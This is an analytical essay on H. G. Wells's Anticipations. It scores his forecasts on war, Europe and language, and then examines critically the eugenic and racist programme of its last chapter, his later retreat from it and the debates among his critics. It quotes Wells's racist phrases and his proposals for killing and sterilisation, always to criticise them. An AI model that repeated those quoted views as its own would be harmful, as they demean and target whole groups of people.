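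Wells went wrong by considering submarines and raiders separately. He pictured submarines attacking alert warships, and raiders as ships that an enemy could see. A submarine attacking merchant ships had slow targets and could hide afterwards. German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War and more than 2,500 in the Second. Britain survived both campaigns, largely because its merchant ships sailed in escorted convoys. American submarines did still more damage to Japan, sinking over half of its merchant tonnage.

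### Germany, America and Europe

Wells's best political forecast was about Germany. He admired its schools and middle class, but he thought the emperor's court stifled criticism and left no room for other able leaders. He thought that to dominate Europe, Germany would have to fight Russia and France and perhaps Britain, possibly all at once. Its new navy would also change British policy and provoke the Americans into building a larger fleet. He expected "a series of wars by land and sea" to shatter the German Empire or force it into great compromises. Two world wars did so, and the naval race helped push Britain towards France and Russia. Germany's submarine campaign, which Wells had thought impossible, was one of the main reasons America joined the first war.

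He also thought the United States would very probably take over Britain's lead in shipping and naval power within two or three decades. In 1922 the two countries agreed to equal strength in battleships, and the American navy pulled far ahead during the Second World War, about ten years later than he had forecast.

Wells predicted that a great industrial region around the Rhine, then divided among six states, would become a single economy within fifty years. Almost exactly fifty years later, in April 1951, six states signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The matching number is partly a coincidence, since Wells's region reached into Switzerland, which has never joined, and Italy was one of the six that signed. He also thought that a federal Europe might "come to something like realization" at the opening of the twenty-first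 century. The European Union has a parliament, a court and, for most of its members, a common currency, but its members keep their own armies and most of their taxes, so "something like" is a fair description.

Wells's forecast for Russia was his worst about any of the great powers. He expected it to remain a country of famines and illiterate peasants, too weak to threaten its neighbours, and thought its western part would be drawn into Europe and its eastern part into Asia. There were terrible famines, but the Soviet Union taught its people to read, did most of the fighting that defeated the German army and became one of two nuclear superpowers. Wells wrote that the chances were "altogether against" a great Slavonic power at the beginning of the twenty-first century. That forecast looked absurd in 1950 and a little better in 2000, after the Soviet Union had broken up, although Russia still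 had thousands of nuclear weapons.

Wells thought the white English-speaking peoples would probably form a federation centred between Chicago and the Atlantic. It would control most of the non-white parts of the British Empire, the rest of the Americas and much of Africa. English-speaking countries have close military alliances but have never shared a government. India became independent in 1947, and most of Britain's African colonies had followed by the late 1960s. Wells treated the people of these countries as subjects for others to govern and did not consider that they might end the empire themselves.

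### Languages

Wells expected better transport and cheap print to give a few large languages an advantage over the rest. Speakers of a small language would have fewer books, worse newspapers and more trouble travelling, so they would have to learn a large one. As more of them did, writers would have even less reason to use the small one.

Wells thought English had spread through emigration and empire, and that in future people would choose a language for the science and serious thought they could read in it. He preferred French by that test. He complained that English publishers sold mostly novels, and recalled seeing three copies of a translated psychology textbook by William James in one Paris shop, though he had never seen the book in England outside his own house. He wrote that English could become the universal language by 2000, but only if its speakers made the world's literature and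 science available in it, and he saw few signs that they would.

Nearly half of the people in the European Union now speak English as a foreign language, while only about one in nine speaks French as one. Wells may have been right about the cause, since English gained enormously when America came to lead in science, but he wrongly assumed that the bookshops of 1901 were a good guide to the rest of the century. He also said that Spanish was "already judged" for lack of readers, but it now has almost 500 million native speakers. He expected smaller languages such as Norwegian and Dutch to take second place, but they have survived as first languages beside English.

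### Scoring the forecasts

Paul Crabtree gave the best-known overall score in *Anticipations: The Remarkable Forecasts of H. G. Wells* (2007). He judged almost 80 per cent of the predictions right or partly right, and about 60 per cent "extremely accurate". The Wilson Quarterly repeated the figures and put the number of predictions in the dozens. Crabtree admitted that he had to use judgement, because Wells wrote in flowing prose, repeated himself and often phrased a forecast as a proposal or a guess. He summarised the book chapter by chapter but did not list the predictions he counted, so readers can't check the percentages.

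Some of Crabtree's summaries are too generous. He counted guerrilla warfare as a successful forecast. Wells did say that rifles would make guerrillas more formidable, but he expected civilised countries to become easier to subdue, because an invader could seize their water, electricity and food routes. Crabtree also credited the chapter on languages with proposing a world encyclopaedia resembling Wikipedia. In that chapter Wells called for the publication of all the world's thought, but mentioned an encyclopaedia only to sneer at an "obsolete" one. He campaigned for a world encyclopaedia in the 1930s, and it is easy to read that idea back into the earlier book. Crabtree also left out the Soviet Union when he judged the world Wells foresaw to be "strikingly similar" to the real one, with some exceptions.

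At least one of his errors makes Wells's forecast look worse than it was. He wrote that Wells did not expect aeroplanes to be perfected until about 1950 or even 2000, but Wells had given those years as outer limits.

Vague wording makes many of the forecasts hard to judge. Wells wrote of the contest between French and German that "the chances seem even that French will emerge on the upper hand", which could mean that French was the favourite or that the odds were fifty-fifty. The tank could count as a success based on the main text or as a failure based on the footnote. *Welcome to the Future*, which grades old predictions about the year 2000, leaves out writers such as Nostradamus who are too vague to mark. That is sensible, but the score then covers only forecasts clear enough to be proved wrong.

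The result also depends on how a scorer divides up the claims. Wells's forecast for Europe included four: wars would break the German Empire, a federal Europe would follow, it would be republican, and French would be its leading language. The first came true, the second partly did, the third partly did because several members are still monarchies, and the fourth did not. If the four are scored as one item, the forecast is partly right, so it adds a full success to the looser count and nothing to the stricter one. Scoring them separately gives 75 per cent on the looser count and 25 per cent on the stricter.

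A percentage also gives easy forecasts the same weight as hard ones. Wells said that motor trucks, cars and buses were "quite obviously coming even now". All three forecasts depended on one assumption, that someone would build a good light engine, so counting them separately credits him three times for one insight. A fair test would compare him with other informed people of 1901 answering the same questions.

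Wells was not always modest about his record. He opened *What is Coming?* (1916) with an article on forecasting, and The Spectator's reviewer wondered whether he was pointing out his past successes or rubbing them in. But in the preface to *The World Set Free* he wrote that the misses in that novel "far outnumber the hits".

The most serious gap is that Wells gave no probabilities, only phrases such as "very probably". Forecasters now often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so overconfidence can raise the score sharply. If "very probably" meant 80 per cent, Wells's forecast of an aeroplane before 1950 scores 0.04, and if it meant 95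 per cent, it scores 0.0025. Neither score accounts for how long before 1950 the Wright brothers flew.

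## The New Republic, its eugenics and its critics since 1901

Wells cared more about who would govern people than about when the aeroplane would arrive. In chapters 3, 5 and 8 of *Anticipations*, he argued that trained people would replace elected politicians. In chapter 9, the last, he described how they would treat everyone else.

### Four new classes

Wells wrote that for four thousand years civilised societies had consisted mainly of peasants who did the work and gentry who directed it, and that machinery was breaking up both classes.

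The gentry were turning into shareholders, who could own a business from any distance without running it. Wells compared them to the Merovingians, early French kings whose officials did the governing. He didn't expect socialists to get rid of them. New machinery costs a great deal before it earns anything, so inventors would keep paying the owners of old wealth for the use of their money. A town that bought out its tramway company would still be paying investors, but as interest on bonds instead of dividends on shares.

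Wells wrote that labourers whom a machine could undercut were falling into the Abyss, along with people from every trade who failed to adapt. He explained the rise of the capable class through bicycle repair, which had drawn in watchmakers, blacksmiths, drapers and errand boys. Unlike a joiner, who could learn his trade once, these men had to understand a machine that kept changing. Wells inferred that they would come to want a scientific education, and that mechanics, engineers, doctors and teachers would grow into one class with common ideas. He contrasted them with brokers, advertisers, business managers and party organisers, who dealt with people's moods instead of natural laws.

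Technical work did grow enormously, and it needs long schooling, but engineers and doctors have never formed a political class of their own. The groups also overlap more than Wells's argument allows. He himself noticed that a waiter might own shares in some remote company, and pension funds have since made a great many employees part-owners.

### The case against elections

Wells said he knew of no argument for elected government that he couldn't knock to pieces "in five minutes". He argued that the average voter has no opinion on most public questions, so there is no popular will to carry out, and elections hand power to whoever is best at winning them. In his account, democracy had spread because machinery weakened the old rulers before anyone was ready to replace them. He thought popular newspapers couldn't give democracy a direction. They could spread alarm, like a cry of "Fire!" in a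 theatre, but a paper that argued steadily for one policy would bore or offend most of its readers.

This is a fair criticism of the idea that a government carries out one collective will. But elections also let people remove a bad government without a war, and Wells gave the citizens of the New Republic no other way to do so.

Wells was badly wrong about demagogues. He thought a shouting orator was unlikely ever again to become the most powerful force in a democratic state, because voters had too many other amusements to gather in large enough crowds. He also rejected the idea that war would produce another Napoleon, except perhaps as an interlude, since "the day of individual leaders is past". Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922, and Hitler, who had built his following largely on speeches, took power in Germany in 1933.

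### From technical skill to power

Wells imagined the New Republic starting as "a sort of outspoken Secret Society". People in laboratories, schools, businesses and the army would find that they shared an aim and work for it openly while the old governments carried on. He saw early signs of this movement in the Navy League, which criticised the running of the British navy, in Andrew Carnegie's gifts to colleges and libraries, and in the American trusts that controlled whole industries. The movement would found schools and publish cheap books, and would eventually be strong enough to take over.

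Wells's best evidence was how governments wasted expertise. A gunnery specialist, he complained, had to let someone "a little ignorant of range and trajectory" tell him where to fire. That is a good reason to let gunners decide how to aim, but not whether to go to war. Everyone can see that an engineer made a mistake if a bridge falls down, but there is no such test for how heavily to tax the rich. Wells called the coming rule "the power of the thing that is provably right", which assumes that such questions have provable answers. The Marxist critic Christopher Caudwell, in *H.G. Wells, A Study in Utopianism* (1938), objected that other people have their own standards of reason and justice, so Wells's perfectly reasonable states don't appeal to them.

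Wells also expected experts to refuse to fight "other men akin to ourselves". In October 1914, 93 German scientists, scholars and artists, including the physicist Max Planck, signed a public defence of their country's conduct in the war. In July 1945, after helping to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned President Truman to limit its use, but the petition never reached him.

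### What the last chapter proposes

Wells based the morality of the New Republic on Darwin and on Malthus, who had argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply. He concluded that whole masses of people were "inferior in their claim upon the future".

- **Killing.** People with transmissible diseases or mental disorders, or an incurable craving for drink, would live "only on sufferance" and on condition that they had no children. The rulers would not "hesitate to kill when that sufferance is abused". They would also kill criminals whom they judged unfit for a free life, using an opiate, and would treat a grave criminal's insanity as "an added reason for death".
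- **Preventing births.** The state would spread knowledge of contraception, clear the slums and make sure that no parent could profit from a child. Its land laws would keep "the black, or yellow, or mean-white squatter on the move". Wells imagined perhaps half the world's people in each generation being prevented or dissuaded from having children.
- **Raising children.** The state would take charge of neglected children at their parents' expense and give every child a good education.

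In the chapter on war, Wells predicted that the dominant nation would be the one most determined to sort through its People of the Abyss and educate, sterilise, export or poison them.

Wells then asked how the New Republic would treat "the inferior races" and answered, "Certainly not as races at all." It would admit efficient people of any colour. The rest were "those swarms of black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who did not meet its needs. He wrote that the world was not a charitable institution, "and I take it they will have to go", and that their lot was "to die out and disappear".

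Wells repeated a string of insults about Jews' looks, manners and money, and said most of these were just as true of other people. He said he did not understand the special hostility towards Jews. He expected them to intermarry and stop being physically distinct within a century or so, and hoped that much of their moral tradition would never die.

### Where the forecast becomes approval

Wells gave his own opinion at the worst point, although nearly all of this is in the future tense and a defender could say that he was only predicting what such rulers would do. He wrote that "the whole tenor and meaning of the world, as I see it" was that these people must go. He also said in his own voice that it was "horrible and criminal" for poor and sickly parents to have ten or twelve children.

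Wells argued for the new morality in the same way. If the universe seems immoral by present standards, he wrote, "we must reconsider these standards and reconstruct our ethics". He reasoned that nature had improved species by killing the weak, so good rulers would help it do so. But a correct account of evolution does not show that anyone ought to imitate it. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had taught Wells, argued in 1893 that moral progress depends on resisting that process. Wells gave a religious answer, that anyone who believed completely in God must believe in "the final rightness of all being". That belief would equally justify disease and famine, which he wanted science to abolish.

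### Contradictions in the programme

Chapter 3 undermines the eugenics of chapter 9. In chapter 3, Wells dismissed the popular fear that the unfit were multiplying, and called the Abyss "a recruited class, not a breeding multitude". He argued that its members died early or left few healthy descendants, and that new victims of mechanical change replaced them. By chapter 9 he was calling the Abyss a "hotbed" of unwanted children. If chapter 3 was right, preventing births in the slums would not empty them, because machines would keep putting people out of work.

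Wells had already published a better argument in an 1896 essay, "Human Evolution, an Artificial Process". He held that people had hardly changed biologically since the Stone Age and that civilisation came from what they taught each other, which points to schools as the remedy.

Wells was also inconsistent about race. In chapter 7 he wrote that there was no Teutonic or Celtic race and never had been, and that no community in Europe was racially pure. Yet he used a racial slur for Black Americans in chapter 3, and in chapter 9 he grouped by colour the people who would "have to go".

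The biology was weak too. Wells thought doctors would easily identify the parents who must not have children. Suppose a disease occurs only in people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents and affects one person in 10,000. With random mating, the faulty version makes up 1 in 100 copies of the gene, and about one person in 50 carries it without being ill. If its share starts at *q* and no affected person has children, the share after *n* generations is *q*/(1 + *nq*), so halving it would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Preventing births works much faster against a disease caused by a single faulty copy, but nobody in 1901 could reliably tell the two kinds apart.

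### The first readers

Many early readers admired the book. The socialist Beatrice Webb praised its "luminous hypotheses" in her diary, though she thought Wells knew too little about social organisations to foresee how governments would work. The novelist Arnold Bennett told Wells that its intellectual vigour had overwhelmed him. The American philosopher William James, who had read *Anticipations* and two of its successors by 1905, thanked Wells and predicted that he would be a great influence for good.

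Other early critics included Joseph Conrad, who complained that Wells seemed to address a select circle and leave out the rest of the world, and F. W. Headley, who reviewed the book unfavourably in *Nature*. In August 1902 the *Literary World* called Wells "a very cocksure person" who was ignorant of history and ethics. Michael Coren, a hostile biographer of Wells, quotes that review in *And the inferior swarms will have to die*, published in The Independent. He also quotes fierce attacks by G. K. Chesterton and Arthur Conan Doyle, but does not say where they made them.

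### What Wells took back

Wells began to retreat from the eugenics of *Anticipations* within two years. In *Mankind in the Making* (1903) he argued that nobody knew "what points to breed for and what points to breed out". He said that health and ability were not single qualities that parents could pass on like eye colour. Chesterton, who became the best-known English opponent of eugenics, later said that Wells deserved a medal as "the Eugenist who destroyed Eugenics".

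On 16 May 1904 Francis Galton, who had coined the word "eugenics", read a paper to the Sociological Society in London. In *Eugenics* (1904) he proposed to get "the useful classes" to contribute more than their share of the next generation, by keeping records of thriving families and discouraging unsuitable marriages. Wells replied that choosing the best people for breeding would always be impossible. He suspected that many criminals were the brightest and boldest members of families living in terrible conditions. But he also said that the hope of improving humanity lay in "the sterilisation of failures". He thus rejected positive eugenics, which encourages births among people judged fit, but kept negative eugenics, which prevents births among those judged unfit. He did not say who counted as a failure, or whether the state should use force.

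The critic John Sutherland, reviewing books on Wells in the London Review of Books in 1995, called this remark a "smoking gun" and said Wells had meant it for Galton alone. Patrick Parrinder, a leading Wells scholar, answered that Wells had made it at a public meeting and that the society had printed it. Parrinder was right about that, since Galton (1905) answered Wells in the society's published papers. Parrinder also described the remark as a call for research, which is harder to accept, because Wells states in it where improvement lies.

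In *A Modern Utopia* (1905) Wells wrote that there would be "no killing, no lethal chambers", though he made an exception for severely deformed or diseased newborns. Couples would need to meet standards of age, health and income before having children. The state would exile people to guarded islands after a third crime or, he suggested, a seventh offence of drunkenness, and would stop them having children there. Sutherland took this to mean castration. Wells suggested "island monasteries and island nunneries", but added that separating the sexes might be unnecessary and cited a doctor who recommended surgical sterilisation. Sutherland exaggerated the method but was right that the policy was compulsory.

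Wells's views on race changed more. In the same book he argued against the idea of inferior races and accepted interracial marriage. Duncan Bell's *Pragmatic Utopianism and Race* connects his attack on the racial theories of the time with his philosophical pragmatism. One passage still resembles his views in 1901. If a truly inferior race existed, Wells wrote, the only logical course would be to exterminate it, by the same marriage and wage laws that applied to everyone, but he went on to doubt that there was one. By 1907 he was writing that there was "no more evil thing in this present world" than race prejudice. That year the socialist Sidney Webb, Beatrice's husband, warned in a pamphlet that Britain might fall "to the Irish and the Jews".

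Wells's contempt for poor families lasted longer. In 1922, in his introduction to a book by the American birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, he complained of "ill-bred, ill-trained swarms of inferior citizens". His clearest break with his earlier views came in 1940, when he campaigned for a declaration of human rights that would forbid sterilising anyone without their free consent.

Wells's biographers Michael Sherborne and W. Warren Wagar hold that he soon abandoned the ideas of 1901, while the historian Fred Siegel argues that he retreated only partway. Each side is right about some of those ideas. Wells dropped nearly all his proposals for killing by 1905 and most of the racism soon afterwards, but he took decades to reject compulsory sterilisation plainly, and he never stopped advocating rule by an unelected elite. In 1932 he told young Liberals at Oxford that he wanted "enlightened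 Nazis". He meant people that disciplined who would serve a world state, and he attacked both Mussolini and Hitler, but he was still arguing against parliaments.

### The dispute since 1992

John Carey's *The Intellectuals and the Masses* (1992) and Coren's biography, published a few months later, made chapter 9 notorious. Carey accused Wells of wanting to get rid of ordinary people, though he devoted another chapter to how Wells's fiction conflicts with that wish. Coren called Wells a racist, an antisemite and a social engineer "of manic proportions".

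Coren had plenty of real evidence, but he exaggerated it. In The Independent he wrote that everyone who did not fit Wells's plan "would be put to death", and cited the phrase "this euthanasia of the weak and sensual". In context, the phrase refers to people dying out because they have no children. Coren also presented an "incurable tendency to social parasitism" as Wells's description of Jews. Wells had written "if the Jew has" such a tendency, and concluded that the law should deal with parasites of every kind. Sutherland also dropped the "if", and said that Wells gave no clear answer about how the New Republic would treat other races, although Wells gives the answer in the next sentence.

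Coren also relied on the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, who said that Wells had found the racial theorist Houston Stewart Chamberlain helpful before writing the book. Chamberlain's history depends on the greatness of the Teutonic race, but Wells said there was no such race, so any debt was probably small.

Michael Foot, a former Labour leader and an admirer of Wells, went too far in defending him. He called the charge of racism "absurd", but the passage about "swarms" is enough to refute him. In his letter to the London Review of Books he dismissed the eugenics as "youthful excursions", but Wells was 37 when he spoke at Galton's meeting. Foot was right to correct Sutherland's speculation about how Wells would have reacted to Nazi crimes "if he had lived to witness" them. Wells died in August 1946, more than a year after Germany surrendered, and had publicly condemned the Nazis for years.

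Parrinder argued that Wells accepted the elimination of these peoples but not genocide. The text partly supports this, because Wells reserved killing for criminals and for sick people who had children, and expected the rest to die out. But the United Nations convention of 1948 counts "measures intended to prevent births" as genocide when a government uses them to destroy a racial group as such. Because Wells named the groups by colour and left unelected rulers to judge their efficiency, it would be a poor defence to say that his test was efficiency and not race.

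The reviewer in the Washington Examiner's *Future Perfect* found the world of *Anticipations* "a whole lot like Hitler's Germany". The two are most alike in their treatment of disabled people. Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a law of 1933 and began killing disabled patients in 1939. But Hitler's state also rested on the idea of a Teutonic master race, an all-powerful leader and hatred of Jews, all of which Wells had rejected in the book. There is also no good evidence that he inspired the policy. German eugenics had its own founders, including Alfred Ploetz, who published his programme in 1895, and Indiana had passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Coren's milder claim, that Wells as a famous novelist helped to make such ideas respectable, is plausible but hard to test.

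The same problem affects attempts to trace technocracy, or rule by technical experts, back to Wells. The American Technocracy movement of the 1930s wanted engineers to run the economy in place of politicians and businessmen, which sounds very like the New Republic. But its leader, Howard Scott, had known the economist Thorstein Veblen, whose *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) is a much closer source. Technology executives who now want engineers to run governments may also sound like Wells, but showing his influence would require evidence that they had read him or had taken the idea from someone who had.
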